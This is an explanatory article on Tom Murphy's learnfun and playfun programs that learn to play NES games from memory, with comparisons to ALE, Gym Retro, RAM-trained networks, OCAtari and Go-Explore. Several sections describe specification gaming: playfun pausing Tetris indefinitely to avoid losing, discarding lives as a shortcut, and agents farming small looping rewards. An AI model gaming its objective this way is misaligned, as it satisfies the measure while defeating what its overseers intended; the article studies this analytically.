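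Clocks also distort the integral because they add to it on every frame. Murphy notes that a shorter sequence therefore scores lower than an otherwise equivalent longer one. This works against Chop, which is meant to remove wasted time.

The program keeps the best replacements, up to about 220, and adds the original sequence to the set. It tests them with the current futures, much as in an ordinary round, and keeps the winner, which may be the original.

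Murphy called the share of replacements that count as improvements the improvability of a state. It may indicate how good the state is, but playfun did not use it. Murphy found that Mario tended to be stuck or close to death when more than 30% of replacements were improvements, and that states where fewer than 5% were improvements tended to be better.

### The coin ledge

World 1-2 tested both the futures and backtracking. Partway through the level, Mario has to pass under a low overhang as enemies come out from beneath it. Random play usually gets him killed there, but playfun found several ways through. In some runs Mario waited, and in others he kicked turtles to clear out the enemies. He could also bounce his head off the ceiling at exactly the right time to land on a turtle.

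The ledge with four coins, where Mario used to get stuck, comes next. He only had to turn around and drop down, so the difficulty was not timing.

But while Mario stayed on the ledge, the program could nearly always find a move that produced a small gain. The counters that reward waiting kept advancing, and bugs in the game let the screen scroll a little even when Mario made no progress.

Murphy added backtracking mainly to solve this problem, and he hoped that Opposites in particular would make Mario walk off the ledge, but it did not work. In the older versions of playfun that got past the ledge, Mario got stuck at a small pit or jumped straight into an enemy.

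Backtracking probably failed because all three acceptance conditions depend on the learned orderings and their weights. A route below the ledge had to score better than staying on the ledge under the same weights that kept Mario there. Murphy acknowledges that backtracking assumes the objective functions are good, and Mario got off the ledge once the weights were correct.

Planners with hand-written goals can also get stuck in dead ends. Schäfer compared two such planners in a Super Mario Bros. clone. One used A*, which extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The other used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. Both had trouble with obstacles that required replanning. However, they had only 40 milliseconds per decision, while playfun took about half a minute for every ten frames, so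 the comparison doesn't show how they would do with more time.

In *TASBOT*, the notes to his code, Murphy (writing as Tom 7, 2013) also lists an earlier search similar to A*, which was very slow and needed a hand-written objective function.

### What a sixth of a second costs

Nearly all of playfun's running time goes into emulating frames. In each round, it runs 40 futures after each of 40 candidates, which makes 1,600 runs. If the futures' lengths are spread evenly between 50 and 800 frames, the average is 425. At 500 microseconds per frame, one round takes

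40 × 40 × 425 × 0.0005 seconds = 340 seconds

of processor time. This produces ten frames, or a sixth of a second of play.

A thousand frames need 100 such rounds, or about 9.4 processor hours. Murphy reports that 1,000 frames took about an hour on a high-end desktop computer that could run 12 threads at once. An hour on 12 threads is 12 thread-hours, so the estimate is in the right range. It can't be exact because it leaves out backtracking, the time processes spend waiting for each other, and the frames the program avoids emulating. Two threads that share a processor core also run more slowly than one thread with the core to itself.

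Backtracking can add a lot of processing time. Testing 220 replacements with 40 futures of average length would take about 1,870 processor-seconds, more than five times as long as an ordinary round.

Murphy, writing as Tom 7 (2013), says in his August 2013 notes, *Learnfun & Playfun*, that he often ran the program for many days on a six-core machine to get a few minutes of play. At the rate given in the paper, five minutes of play would take about 18 hours, so he was probably using slower settings or a slower version by then.

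The number of futures strongly affects the amount of computation because it sets both the number of candidates and the number of runs after each one. Raising it from 40 to 50, as Murphy did for one long run at the coin ledge, increases the computation by 56%. It seemed to him that more futures always improved the play.

The 1,600 runs don't depend on each other, so several processors can share them. The emulator could use only one thread, so Murphy wrote a system called MARIONET that starts many copies of the emulator. A master process sends savestates and lists of inputs to helper processes and collects the results. The speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processes, up to the machine's 12 threads. However, the master can't begin the next round until the slowest helper has finished.

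Playfun also saves time by caching results. Before it emulates a frame, it checks whether it has already played the same input from exactly the same state, and if so, it loads the stored result. This helps with mutants, because they share their first half with the original future. It also helps when the game ignores some buttons, because different inputs can then lead to the same state.

Each process stored up to 100,000 states in about 3 gigabytes of memory. Caching made an ordinary step about 13% slower, so Murphy estimated that it saved time overall when more than about 13% of lookups found a match. At first none did, because a bug made the program compare the memory locations of the stored states instead of their contents. MARIONET also made matches less common, because each helper had its own cache and couldn't use results from the others.

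### The constants Murphy disliked

Playfun depends on many numbers that Murphy set by hand, including the 40 futures, the 5 it drops, the 7 it mutates, and the limits on future lengths and motif weights. He described each of them as a source of personal shame. Backtracking added more, such as how often to go back and how far.

Murphy thought the limits on future length were the hardest to justify. The longest futures must outlast the delay between Mario's death and his return to a checkpoint, or the program can't properly avoid death. That delay differs from game to game, so choosing the limit requires knowledge that the program was supposed to do without. A recording of a player dying in the game could supply it, but he did not want to complicate what learnfun had to learn.

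He had ideas for replacing some of the other constants. Playfun does as much work between levels, when controller input has no effect, as it does during a difficult jump, so it could vary the number of futures according to how much there was to gain. Backtracking could keep going further into the past until improvability began to fall. A Markov model, which gives the probability of the next input based on the last few, could replace motifs and learn new input patterns during play, though someone would still have to choose how many past inputs it uses.

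Murphy did not make these changes before the paper's deadline. He had tuned the constants on Super Mario Bros. and used the same settings for every other game he tried.

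## On which games did the method work, and why did it fail on others?

Murphy developed learnfun and playfun on Super Mario Bros., then ran them on six other games and reported on all seven. For each of the other six, he recorded himself playing briefly, kept the Mario settings and published the result of the first run.

This makes the other six games a fairer test than Super Mario Bros., since Murphy didn't tune the programs for them or leave out the failures. The evidence is still weak, because both programs make random choices and one run per game can't show how much of a result was luck. Murphy also didn't run a simpler method on the same games for comparison. Random playback of the motifs would have been an obvious one, because his early searches did little better than that. He wrote the programs, recorded the demonstrations and judged the play himself, mostly by watching it.

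| Game | What rises as play goes well | Result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Position, level, world, score | Beats 1-1 every time and beat 1-2 in about three tries out of three; limited success in 1-3 | Loses all its lives in 1-3 |
| Adventure Island | Probably much the same | Beats several levels and reaches a cave | Jumps into holes, and finally into a skull surrounded by fireballs |
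| Pac-Man | Score | Dodges ghosts at very close range | Dies on the first level with 13 dots left |
| The Karate Kid | Nothing that tracks the main goal, which is to lower the opponent's health | Reaches the last round of the tournament | Ties the last fight, which counts as a loss |
| Bubble Bobble | Score and level, but not position | Reaches level 5; the demonstration ended at the start of level 4 | Wastes lives early and pauses for long periods |
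| Color a Dinosaur | Nothing | Colors two dinosaurs, apparently at random | The game has no goal |
| Tetris | Score, including a few points for placing a piece | Clears no lines | Stacks pieces badly, then pauses and never resumes |

### Running to the right

Super Mario Bros. and Adventure Island suit the method because the character's position value rises most of the time when play goes well. A future in which the character runs right and survives usually increases that value, so the search can use it to choose between futures.

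Adventure Island has fewer obstacles than Super Mario Bros. People find it hard mainly because it is fast, and speed doesn't matter to a program that can stop the game between frames. Once the hero, Master Higgins, had a weapon, the program aimed it at enemies that had not yet appeared on the screen, presumably because it had already run into them in the futures it simulated.

Higgins also bumped into rocks until his health was almost gone, and only then became careful. Losing health may have had little effect on how the program rated its moves until he was so weak that many of the futures ended in his death.

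Murphy doubted that the program could finish Super Mario Bros., because Worlds 7-4 and 8-4 contain puzzles that Mario can't solve by running right and avoiding obstacles. In the TASVideos discussion that Patashu started, Nach pointed out that BisqBot had got several worlds into the game, while playfun reached only 1-3. BisqBot had an advantage because its author wrote its goals for this game. Someone else wanted to see what playfun would do with a record-speed run as its demonstration. Patashu expected no improvement, because learnfun only identifies which addresses tend to rise and which inputs are common in a recording.

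### When dying looks like a shortcut

In several games, the program threw away lives early on, probably for the same reason that Mario jumped into the pit in World 1-3. Dying set him back only a short distance, and a small setback may be the best result available if the other futures are making no progress.

In Bubble Bobble, a small dinosaur called Bub clears monsters from a series of single-screen caves. He reappears in a corner soon after he dies, and Murphy thought the program was using death as a quick way to get there. The program wasted Bub's lives until only one was left, then played carefully. The likely reason is that dying would then lose the game, which probably meant a much larger drop in the objectives.

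Murphy later posted a video of Gradius, a side-scrolling shooter, in which the same thing happened. Scimeca's *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games* reports that the ship destroyed itself whenever bullets trapped it, until one life remained, and then played very well. Scimeca suggests that the program understood what was at stake, but the objectives alone would explain the change if losing the last life lowers them much more than losing an earlier one.

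### A good score and a missing goal

Pac-Man has a simple objective, the score, and no time limit. Murphy thought a good planner could probably solve the game using the score alone. His program was very good at avoiding ghosts. Pac-Man chased them down corridors and turned straight toward them, because the futures the program had tested showed that the ghosts would change direction in time. Around frame 6,700, nearly two minutes into the run, he slipped into a narrow gap between two ghosts, touched the wall and came out unharmed.

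However, Pac-Man often ignored nearby dots and changed direction in the middle of corridors. Murphy found the ignored dots hard to explain. One possible reason is that playfun scores a future only by how it ends, so eating a dot now counts no more than eating it ten seconds later. The number of dots may not matter either, because under the simplest scoring rule in the paper, a future in which he eats one dot counts as much as one in which he eats twenty.

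While dots were plentiful, this caused little trouble. Near the end of the level, Pac-Man got so far from the remaining dots that none of his futures brought him near one. The longest futures last about 13 seconds, but random motifs probably made him double back so often that he covered little ground. With no other objective, he ran into the ghosts.

The problem in The Karate Kid was the objective. The game opens with a tournament against four opponents, and the player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health, which learnfun's orderings can't express. Daniel, the player's character, sometimes faced away from his opponent or punched when nobody was near. He also used up his limited supply of powerful crane kicks on the weak early opponents. Learnfun would usually leave a supply that shrinks with use out of the objective, so there was little penalty for wasting the kicks.

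Even so, Daniel got further than he had in Murphy's demonstration, which lasted 1,644 frames, or 27 seconds, and covered only the first two opponents. Murphy doesn't explain how. Some byte may rise when the player wins a fight, and an 800-frame future that begins early in a fight could reach the end of it, since the demonstration averages about 820 frames per opponent. The early opponents may also lose to almost any series of punches and kicks. Playing the motifs at random would have helped to separate these explanations.

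In the last round, Daniel and his opponent reached zero health at the same moment. The game awards ties to the opponent, so the program ended up back at the title screen.

In Color a Dinosaur, players fill in parts of a picture with color. The game has no goal for learnfun to find, and Murphy couldn't identify one for human players either.

### Pausing in Bubble Bobble

In many NES games, the Start button both begins and pauses the game. Playfun is likely to press Start during play if the button appears in the motifs. Learnfun ignores everything before the first button press, but Bubble Bobble requires two presses of Start to enter the game, so the second press becomes part of a motif.

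Even a game that needs only one press of Start can cause this problem, because a person holds the button down for more than one frame. In his instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *paralin/tasbot*, Murphy suggests editing the recording so that Start is down for a single frame, and leaves the reader to decide whether that is cheating.

Pausing must also count as progress for the program to choose Start. Bub and the monsters stop moving during a pause, but Murphy thinks the byte tracking the music keeps advancing, so pausing would count as a small improvement, like any other waiting.

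Here is an example with invented scores. Bub is on his last life, with monsters closing in. A future that ends with the game paused gains 1 point, and a future that ends in his death loses 20. The program has 40 futures and is choosing between two moves:

- **Play on:** 35 futures end in Bub's death. The other 5 press Start in time and gain 1 point each. The optimistic score counts only gains, so it is 5.
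- **Press Start:** 25 futures leave the game paused and gain 1 point each. The other 15 press Start again, resume the game and end in Bub's death. The optimistic score is 25.

The program therefore pauses the game but keeps searching. Because the monsters aren't moving, it can try many new futures from almost the same position.

Eventually, the program may find a future in which it presses Start and Bub then kills several monsters, for a gain of 30 points. Resuming the game then earns 30 points from this future and 5 from the futures that pause again in time. The total of 35 is higher than the 25 points for staying paused, so Bub starts moving again.

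In one difficult position, the program paused the game for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time. The pause lasted 100 rounds, enough to use up all the original inputs in an 800-frame future, and would have taken about an hour to compute at Murphy's usual speed. The program then resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Wireheading :)* considered this the most interesting observation in the paper. Pausing gave the program more chances to search, and it eventually found a way out because Bub wasn't truly trapped.

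Murphy was surprised that the method worked at all on Bubble Bobble, because Bub's position doesn't rise steadily as he progresses and the game offers few immediate rewards. Bub bounced on his own bubbles, much as he would with a person playing. He also trapped monsters in bubbles and popped them while facing away from them, which Murphy hadn't known was possible.

Murphy stopped the search at level 5, partly because the program was pausing so much and partly because he wanted to try other games before the conference deadline, so it might have gone further. His demonstration ended at level 4 simply because he stopped recording there, so it doesn't measure difficulty either.

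He found the pauses annoying but didn't want to ban the Start button. Instead, he proposed letting playfun skip a turn, so that it could replace its futures without advancing the game. This would give the program the benefit of pausing even in games without a pause button.

### Pausing in Tetris

Tetris has several menu screens, which caused two problems. Start was again among the motifs, so the program kept entering the menu and returning to the title screen, and it took several seconds to begin playing. Menus also filled the first fifth of the demonstration, so about two of the tenths from which learnfun builds orderings contained no pieces.

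Murphy judged the program's placement of the pieces to be worse than random. He suspected this was because placing a piece earns a few points, so the program would gain by putting pieces down as soon as possible, wherever they landed.

Clearing a line earns more, but random search is much less likely to find a way to do it. A row is ten squares wide and each piece covers four squares, so clearing the first line takes at least three well-placed pieces. A search with a suitable objective can do far better, as Antithesis's Tetris program showed.

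As the screen filled, playfun began to place pieces a little more sensibly, probably because some of its futures now reached the end of the game. It still cleared no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused the game by pressing Start and never resumed it.

The reason is probably the same as in Bubble Bobble. Murphy's graph of the learned objectives for Tetris appears to include frame counters, which rise smoothly throughout the demonstration. If these keep running while the game is paused, waiting produces a small gain. Resuming leads to a loss whichever buttons the program presses, so new futures can't help.

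Another commenter in *Wireheading :)* argued that the program would still pause before losing even if it could search far enough ahead to complete lines. A deeper search might keep the stack low for longer, but once a loss became unavoidable, pausing would score better than playing on.

### Later games

*Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a conference talk by Murphy, claims that the method works on "dozens of games without modification". It describes some of the new results as impressive and others as "hilariously bad", but names no games and gives no figures. The instructions on ecosyste.ms claim only that the programs work well enough to play "easy" games without customization. They also mention a tool for charting how the ball was distributed across the three screens of the NES game Pinball, so Murphy had probably tried that game too, but they don't give the result.

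His second video, from August 2013, included The Legend of Zelda and Punch-Out. *l2p, AI* (Going To Maine, 2013), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, described the program as "doing okay" at the games in the video. Scimeca, however, considered Zelda a clear failure and thought its conditions for winning were harder to express in numbers than those of Gradius. Zelda players explore in every direction and often return to places they have visited, so the character's position is a poor measure of progress. Menus may also have been a problem again, because one MetaFilter user joked about the name-entry screen.

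Scimeca also writes that the program can master any NES game that keeps score, but Murphy's results contradict this. The program failed to finish the first level of Pac-Man and cleared no lines in Tetris, and both games keep score.

Very little evidence comes from anyone other than Murphy. ausretrogamer's *Skynet Can Now Play Galaga!* (2018) includes a Jordan Rathbone video of Murphy's programs playing Galaga, a shooter. The post mentions a surprise ending but doesn't give the score, the level reached or the number of attempts. Nobody appears to have published an independent reimplementation with measured results, or to have repeated Murphy's tests on his seven games.

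## What other ways are there to find meaning in a game's memory?

Learnfun had trouble with The Karate Kid and Tetris partly because one recording shows little about what each byte means. There are at least four other ways to learn what the bytes mean, and each needs something different from a person.

| Approach | What a person supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label addresses by hand | The address, format and meaning of each variable in every game | Wrong formats, and copies mistaken for originals |
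| Train a network on the raw bytes | A reward, which usually depends on hand-made labels | Unstable results, and no readable account of what the bytes mean |
| Change something and watch the game | A starting savestate and an idea of what to look for | Delayed effects, and states that normal play can't reach |
| Have a language model read the game's code | The code and a way to test the answer | Plausible code that misreads a value |

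### Labels written by people

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a widely used set of Atari 2600 games for testing learning programs. As *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) explains, a layer of code between the emulator and the learning program identifies the score and detects when the game has ended. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) points out that, for each game, someone has to find the score in memory and work out the conditions that end play. The Atari suits this approach because most of its games are short and show a score, while games on later consoles are longer and rely less on scores.

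Gym Retro, a toolkit that turns console games into learning tasks, keeps the labels in text files. Its successor, stable-retro, does the same and accepts games for ten systems, including the NES. Gym Retro's *Game Integration* gives the addresses for Airstriker, a shooter for the Sega Genesis. Cut down to two variables, the file data.json looks like this:

```
{"info": {
   "score": {"address": 16712270, "type": ">u4"},
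   "lives": {"address": 16712282, "type": ">u2"}}}
```

The code ">u4" means that the score is an unsigned number of four bytes, with the most significant byte first. A second file, scenario.json, sets the reward and the end condition. Under the rules in Farama Foundation's *Game Integration*, the guide to stable-retro, a minimal version would be:

```
{"reward": {"variables": {"score": {"reward": 1.0}}},
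 "done":   {"variables": {"lives": {"op": "zero"}}}}
```

By default, the reward depends on the change in a variable since the previous step, so a rise from 200 to 220 earns 20 points. Play ends when the number of lives reaches 0.

These files are short but easy to get wrong. If the score takes two bytes and the file specifies four, everything may work until a later level, when the game starts using the neighboring bytes and the score becomes enormous. A wrong format can also go unnoticed for a while, as Antithesis's engineers found with the Tetris line counter. The guide suggests watching how a value changes during play. If a byte drops from 144 to 137 under one reading and from 90 to 89 under another, it probably holds decimal digits.

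Scores that occupy one byte per digit, as in Super Mario Bros., need extra care. When the score goes from 190 to 200, the hundreds digit rises by 1, worth 100 points, and the tens digit falls by 9. The scenario file has separate coefficients for rises and falls, called "reward" and "penalty". With both set to 10 for the tens digit, the total is 100 − 90 = 10, which is correct. If the file's author sets only the reward, the fall is ignored and the program receives 100 points instead of 10.

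Correct labels can still produce a poor goal. The Farama Foundation warns in its guide that in some games a player can earn unlimited points by standing still and attacking the same enemy each time it reappears. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the same problem on the Atari, where a program can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what people would consider the point of the game. The foundation's ideal reward is a single point for beating the game, but it says existing algorithms can't learn from a reward so hard to get.

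Stable-retro also blocks the Start button unless the scenario file allows it, which is the simple fix for pausing that Murphy didn't want to use.

### Networks that learn from raw bytes

A neural network can take the whole memory as input without any labels. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) tried this with all 128 bytes of the console's RAM. It used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. The program makes only random moves at first, then gradually reduces their share to 10% and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

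The networks still got their reward from ALE, so a person had already decided what counted as winning. The networks only had to learn which bytes help predict the score.

Sygnowski and Michalewski trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and another with four. They compared both with a 2013 network design that learns from the screen, and with an earlier program that learned from RAM:

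| Program | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen network | 213.14 | 1,808 | 54.0 |
| RAM network, two hidden layers | 99.56 | 1,360 | 58.25 |
| RAM network, four hidden layers | 178.0 | 2,680 | 66.25 |
| Earlier RAM program | 4.0 | 593.7 | 29.3 |

In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, the larger RAM network scored almost 50% more than the screen network. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against bricks, the screen network did better. None of the programs played Bowling well.

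The network scores come from the best test during each training run, so they overstate how well the networks play. Using the best test also favors networks whose results vary a lot, and the RAM networks' results varied most. When Sygnowski and Michalewski retested the Breakout networks with new random seeds, all their scores fell by about 30%, including the screen network's.

To make training steadier, they tried dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. With dropout, the larger network's best score rose to 2,805 in Seaquest but fell to 122.25 in Breakout. The two networks that were given both the screen and the memory scored lower than the screen network in both games.

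The trained weights showed that the network depended heavily on bytes 95 to 105 in Breakout and bytes 90 to 105 in Seaquest. Someone labeling the games' variables could start with those bytes, but the weights don't identify what any of them stores. According to Sygnowski and Michalewski, the agents did not take into account Seaquest's counters for oxygen and rescued divers, even though the submarine is lost if its oxygen runs out.

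These experiments are a decade old and used an algorithm that was simple even for its time. *Marti-5* (2025) stated that deep learning agents usually do better with the screen than with RAM. Objects near each other in the game are close together on the screen, but in memory their positions are numbers in bytes that may be far apart. *Marti-5* trained its own system on RAM anyway, because its theory of the brain assumes input that earlier visual areas have already processed.

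A network can also learn from memory without a reward. *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) describes networks that predict every bit of the Atari's next memory state from the current state and the player's action. The training data come from recorded play, so nobody has to label them. But even perfect predictions wouldn't show which changes in memory are good for the player.

### From bytes to objects

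Game scores are a crude test of what a network has learned, because a program can score well while ignoring much of the game. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used labeled memory to test what networks had learned. They consulted commented disassemblies, much like the one for Super Mario Bros., and checked the addresses of 308 variables in 22 games, including the positions of players, enemies and balls, as well as scores, clocks and lives.

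They then trained networks on the screen alone. For each variable, they fitted a linear classifier to predict its value from the network's output. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.14 on average, their own unsupervised method scored 0.68, and a network trained directly on the labels scored 0.82. These scores measure how well the networks extract information from the screen, not how accurate the memory labels are.

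One of the failures resembles learnfun's problem with clocks. Some of the networks learned by distinguishing pairs of consecutive frames from pairs taken at different times. In Boxing, a network can do this using only the countdown clock on the screen. One such network scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 for the player's horizontal position and 0.04 for the opponent's vertical position. Anand and colleagues' method compared small patches of the screen as well as whole frames, and raised the score for the player's horizontal position to 0.56.

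Knowing which address stores an object's position doesn't always reveal where the object is. In Kangaroo, for example, the player's height is stored as a category, and other games add an offset when they draw an object. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) turned such bytes into lists of objects with positions, sizes and colors in *OCAtari*. They had people or programs play each game while a separate tool tracked objects on the screen by their color, then looked for correlations between the objects' properties and each of the 128 bytes of memory. They could also change a byte and see what moved on the screen. They used what they learned to write code for each game that calculates the objects from memory.

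To check the result, they compared the objects calculated from memory with those found by color. An object counted as correct if the two methods placed its center no more than five pixels apart. The F1 score averaged 94% across seven games, ranging from 87% in Ms. Pac-Man to 99% in Tennis. Two neural networks that learned to find objects on the screen without labels averaged 31% and 77%.

The 94% measures agreement between two methods that the same team wrote, so an error they share wouldn't lower it. Some disagreements occur because the memory method does better. It keeps track of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man when they blink and the color method can't detect them. The memory method was also about 50 times faster and covered 44 games when the paper appeared.

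However, memory doesn't contain everything a player sees. Delfosse and colleagues couldn't recover the mazes in Pac-Man and Ms. Pac-Man, because the layout isn't in RAM. A program that read only RAM would have to learn where the walls are by running into them.

### Changing something and watching the result

Correlations can mislead when several bytes change together. For example, a game might have three such bytes. A holds the character's horizontal position, B is a copy of A that the game rewrites on every frame, and C is a frame counter. If the character runs right at one pixel per frame in the demonstration, all three rise by 1 on each frame, and Learnfun would have no basis for ranking one above the others.

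A program with an emulator can do an experiment. It loads a savestate in which all three bytes hold 50, adds 20 to one of them and runs the game for one frame without pressing any buttons. It then reloads the savestate and tries the next byte:

| Change before the frame | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards | Character's position on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
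| Add 20 to A | 70 | 70 | 51 | 70 |
| Add 20 to B | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| Add 20 to C | 50 | 50 | 71 | 50 |

Only the change to A moves the character. The game overwrites the change to B, and the change to C lasts but has no visible effect. The emulator is deterministic, so any difference from the first row must result from the edit. The program compares f(s, a) with f(s′, a), where s is the original state, s′ is the edited state and a is the input.

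A longer demonstration could distinguish the counter from the position, because the counter would keep rising when the character stopped. But no demonstration could distinguish A from B, because B always matches A.

For a search that only reads memory, an exact copy of a variable is as useful as the original, but a copy may stop matching. For example, the high score equals the current score during a record game, but it doesn't return to 0 when the next game starts. The Farama Foundation gives the high score as the most common example of a copy mistaken for the original, and recommends finding it with the same kind of edit. If changing a variable has no effect on the game, it is probably a copy.

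That test has to run the game for a while, because some changes take effect only later. Giving the player more lives may make no difference until the character next dies. A program that ran the game for just one frame would mistake the original byte for a copy.

Edits can also create states that normal play never reaches. Mario's horizontal position takes two bytes, and adding 1 to the first moves him 256 pixels, which might put him inside a wall. What happens next may be a poor guide to the ordinary game. Some effects may appear only when two bytes change together. The NES's 2,048 bytes allow 522,240 single-byte changes from one savestate. At Murphy's speed of 500 microseconds per frame, testing each for one frame takes less than five minutes, but testing every change to every pair of bytes would take about two years.

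Murphy himself used memory edits in *The glEnd() of Zelda* (2016). According to *Mechanics Automatically Recognized via Interactive Observation* (Summerville, Osborn and colleagues, 2017), his program moved the character to different points on the screen by writing new positions into memory. It then checked which tiles were solid and whether the character fell, which reveals gravity. This required some knowledge of how each game uses its memory.

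Summerville and colleagues avoided that requirement by changing the button presses instead of the bytes. They wanted to measure how characters jump in NES platform games. A person first played each game to a safe place and saved the state. The program then held the jump button for one frame, waited 120 frames and reloaded the savestate. It repeated this with the button held one frame longer each time, up to 120 frames. The whole series takes 21,660 frames, or about six minutes of game time.

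The program read the positions of moving graphics directly from the console's graphics memory, which uses the same format in every game. It combined small pieces that usually appeared side by side into whole characters and followed each one from frame to frame. To find the player's character, it looked for something that started on the ground, rose, fell and landed at the same height. It then divided each jump into phases and fitted this equation to each phase:

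y(t) = y₀ + (v + m·v₀)t + a·t²

Here, y(t) is the character's height after t frames, y₀ is the height at the start of the phase and v₀ is the speed carried over from the previous phase. The program estimates a new speed that the game may set (v), the fraction of the old speed that remains (m) and the effect of gravity (a).

The experiments covered 48 games, about 30% of the platform games for the NES, and revealed details that would be hard to see in an ordinary recording. In Metroid, holding the jump button for 1 to 10 frames always produces the same jump, while holding it for 11 produces a different one. In the first two Mega Man games, holding the button affects the jump for up to 12 frames, but from the third game onward the limit is 20.

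The method worked less well when a game didn't follow the equation. The hero of Castlevania moves along a fixed path that only resembles a parabola, and the hero of Ghosts 'n Goblins rises in jerky steps. The researchers had also chosen games they knew involved jumping, and the program didn't identify on its own which button to press.

*CHARDA* (2017), by Summerville, Osborn and Michael Mateas, describes a more general program. It takes recorded movement with the matching button presses, divides the movement into phases that follow different rules, and looks for the event that causes each change of phase. For Mario, it separated an ordinary jump from the phase after the player releases the A button, and found that he starts to fall at the top of the jump. It also identified landing on something solid as the cause of his return to the ground. The program gets these causes from observation,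 but it has the advantage of being given every button press.

Rules like these could help a program plan, but they don't give it a goal. The same is true of maps, which might have helped playfun with Zelda. *Automatic Mapping of NES Games with Mappy* (2017) describes a program that maps certain kinds of NES games. It points out that a program with no record of a game's layout can't plan to fetch an item from one room to open an exit in another.

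### Language models that read the code

A game's program code shows how the game uses each byte of memory, so a language model that can read the code might find where the score is stored without watching any play. There appears to be little published evidence on how well this works with emulators.

*Octax* (2025) turns games for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s, into learning tasks. Its developers worked out the scores and end conditions by analyzing the games' program code and monitoring memory during play. CHIP-8 games keep important values in registers, which are numbered storage places in the virtual processor, and a model's scoring code would have to account for how each game uses them. In Brix, V5 holds the score and V14 the remaining lives. Pong uses V14 for both players' scores, with one in the tens digit and the other in the units. The correct score for learning is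 the tens digit minus the units digit, so a value of 53 means that the learning program is ahead by 2.

Suppose a language model correctly identified V14 as Pong's score but wrote code that returned the whole number. Each point for the learning program would raise the reward by 10, but each point for its opponent would also raise it by 1. The code would run without errors, and the reward would rise whenever the program played well. A test that let the opponent score would expose the mistake.

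## How does a search get through games where the score gives no guidance?

Correct scoring code is little help while the score stays at 0. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which an explorer searches a pyramid of rooms, the first points come from picking up a golden key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the explorer must first climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder. None of these steps earns a point, and all of them take place in the first of 24 rooms. A standard deep Q-learning program still scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

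The Legend of Zelda and Metroid, two NES games from 1986, keep no score. Zelda has 128 screens above ground and more than 230 rooms in nine dungeons. The last dungeon stays closed until the player has collected a piece of the Triforce from each of the other eight. In Metroid, opening a red door takes five missiles, so a player who fires them at enemies on the way can't open it.

Playfun is badly suited to such games because it looks at most 13 seconds ahead and keeps only one line of play. If it needs an item in a direction it abandoned an hour earlier, it has no stored state there to return to.

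### Why a bonus for new places is not enough

One remedy is to reward the program for reaching unfamiliar states. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) tested this on Montezuma's Revenge and counted the rooms visited by reading memory address 0x83, which holds the current room number. After 50 million frames, a program with an exploration bonus had visited 15 rooms, while one without it had visited two.

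Later programs with such bonuses did better, but the best averaged only about 11,500 points. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suspected two causes of the low scores, which they named detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a promising place. Suppose a program starts between two mazes and gets halfway through the western one, using up the bonuses as it goes. It then moves to the eastern maze and explores all of it. The path back to the middle of the western maze no longer earns a bonus, so the program has no reward to guide it to the unexplored half.

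Derailment happens when a program fails to return to a promising place because it keeps taking random actions to explore. If the way back takes 500 exact actions and the program has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it arrives about once in 150 attempts (0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066).

A savestate solves both problems, because the program can reload the promising place exactly, however long ago it was there.

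### One savestate per cell

A game has far too many states to save them all, and many differ only in trivial ways, such as the position of one enemy. Search programs therefore group states into cells. A cell is a group of states that the search treats as the same, such as all states with the character in one small region of a room. The search keeps one savestate for each cell it has reached, and repeats four steps:

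1. Choose a cell.
2. Load its savestate.
3. Press buttons, often at random, for a few seconds.
4. Save a state for every new cell, and replace the savestate of a known cell if the new one is better.

A search can make progress without using the score by saving states and continuing from them. Suppose a route has five obstacles, and a burst of random input has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each one. A program that starts from the beginning each time needs about 100^5, or 10 billion, attempts to get past all five. A program that saves a state after each obstacle and always continues from the newest one needs about 100 bursts per obstacle, or 500 in total. Even if it chooses among its saved states at random, it needs only about 100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500 = 1,500 bursts.

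### Go-Explore's exploration phase

Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs built a program called Go-Explore around this loop. Its exploration phase produces input sequences, and a second phase uses them to train a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on what is on the screen.

In the simplest version, the program groups frames into cells by their appearance. It converts each frame to grayscale, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and reduces the brightness to eight levels. Frames that then look identical belong to the same cell, so small movements tend not to change the cell, but walking across the room does. This requires no knowledge of the game, although the researchers chose the image size and number of brightness levels by testing many combinations.

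Numbers that suit one game may fail in another. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, which *Nature* published in 2021, had the program choose its own picture size and number of brightness levels. At regular intervals, it tries different settings on a sample of recent frames and rates each setting by

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that the setting produces, T is the target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, up to a maximum of 1. If T is 100, a setting that produces 100 equally full cells gets a rating of 1, and one that produces 400 equally full cells gets 1/√4 = 0.5. The formula is more lenient toward too few cells. Even two equally full cells get 0.71.

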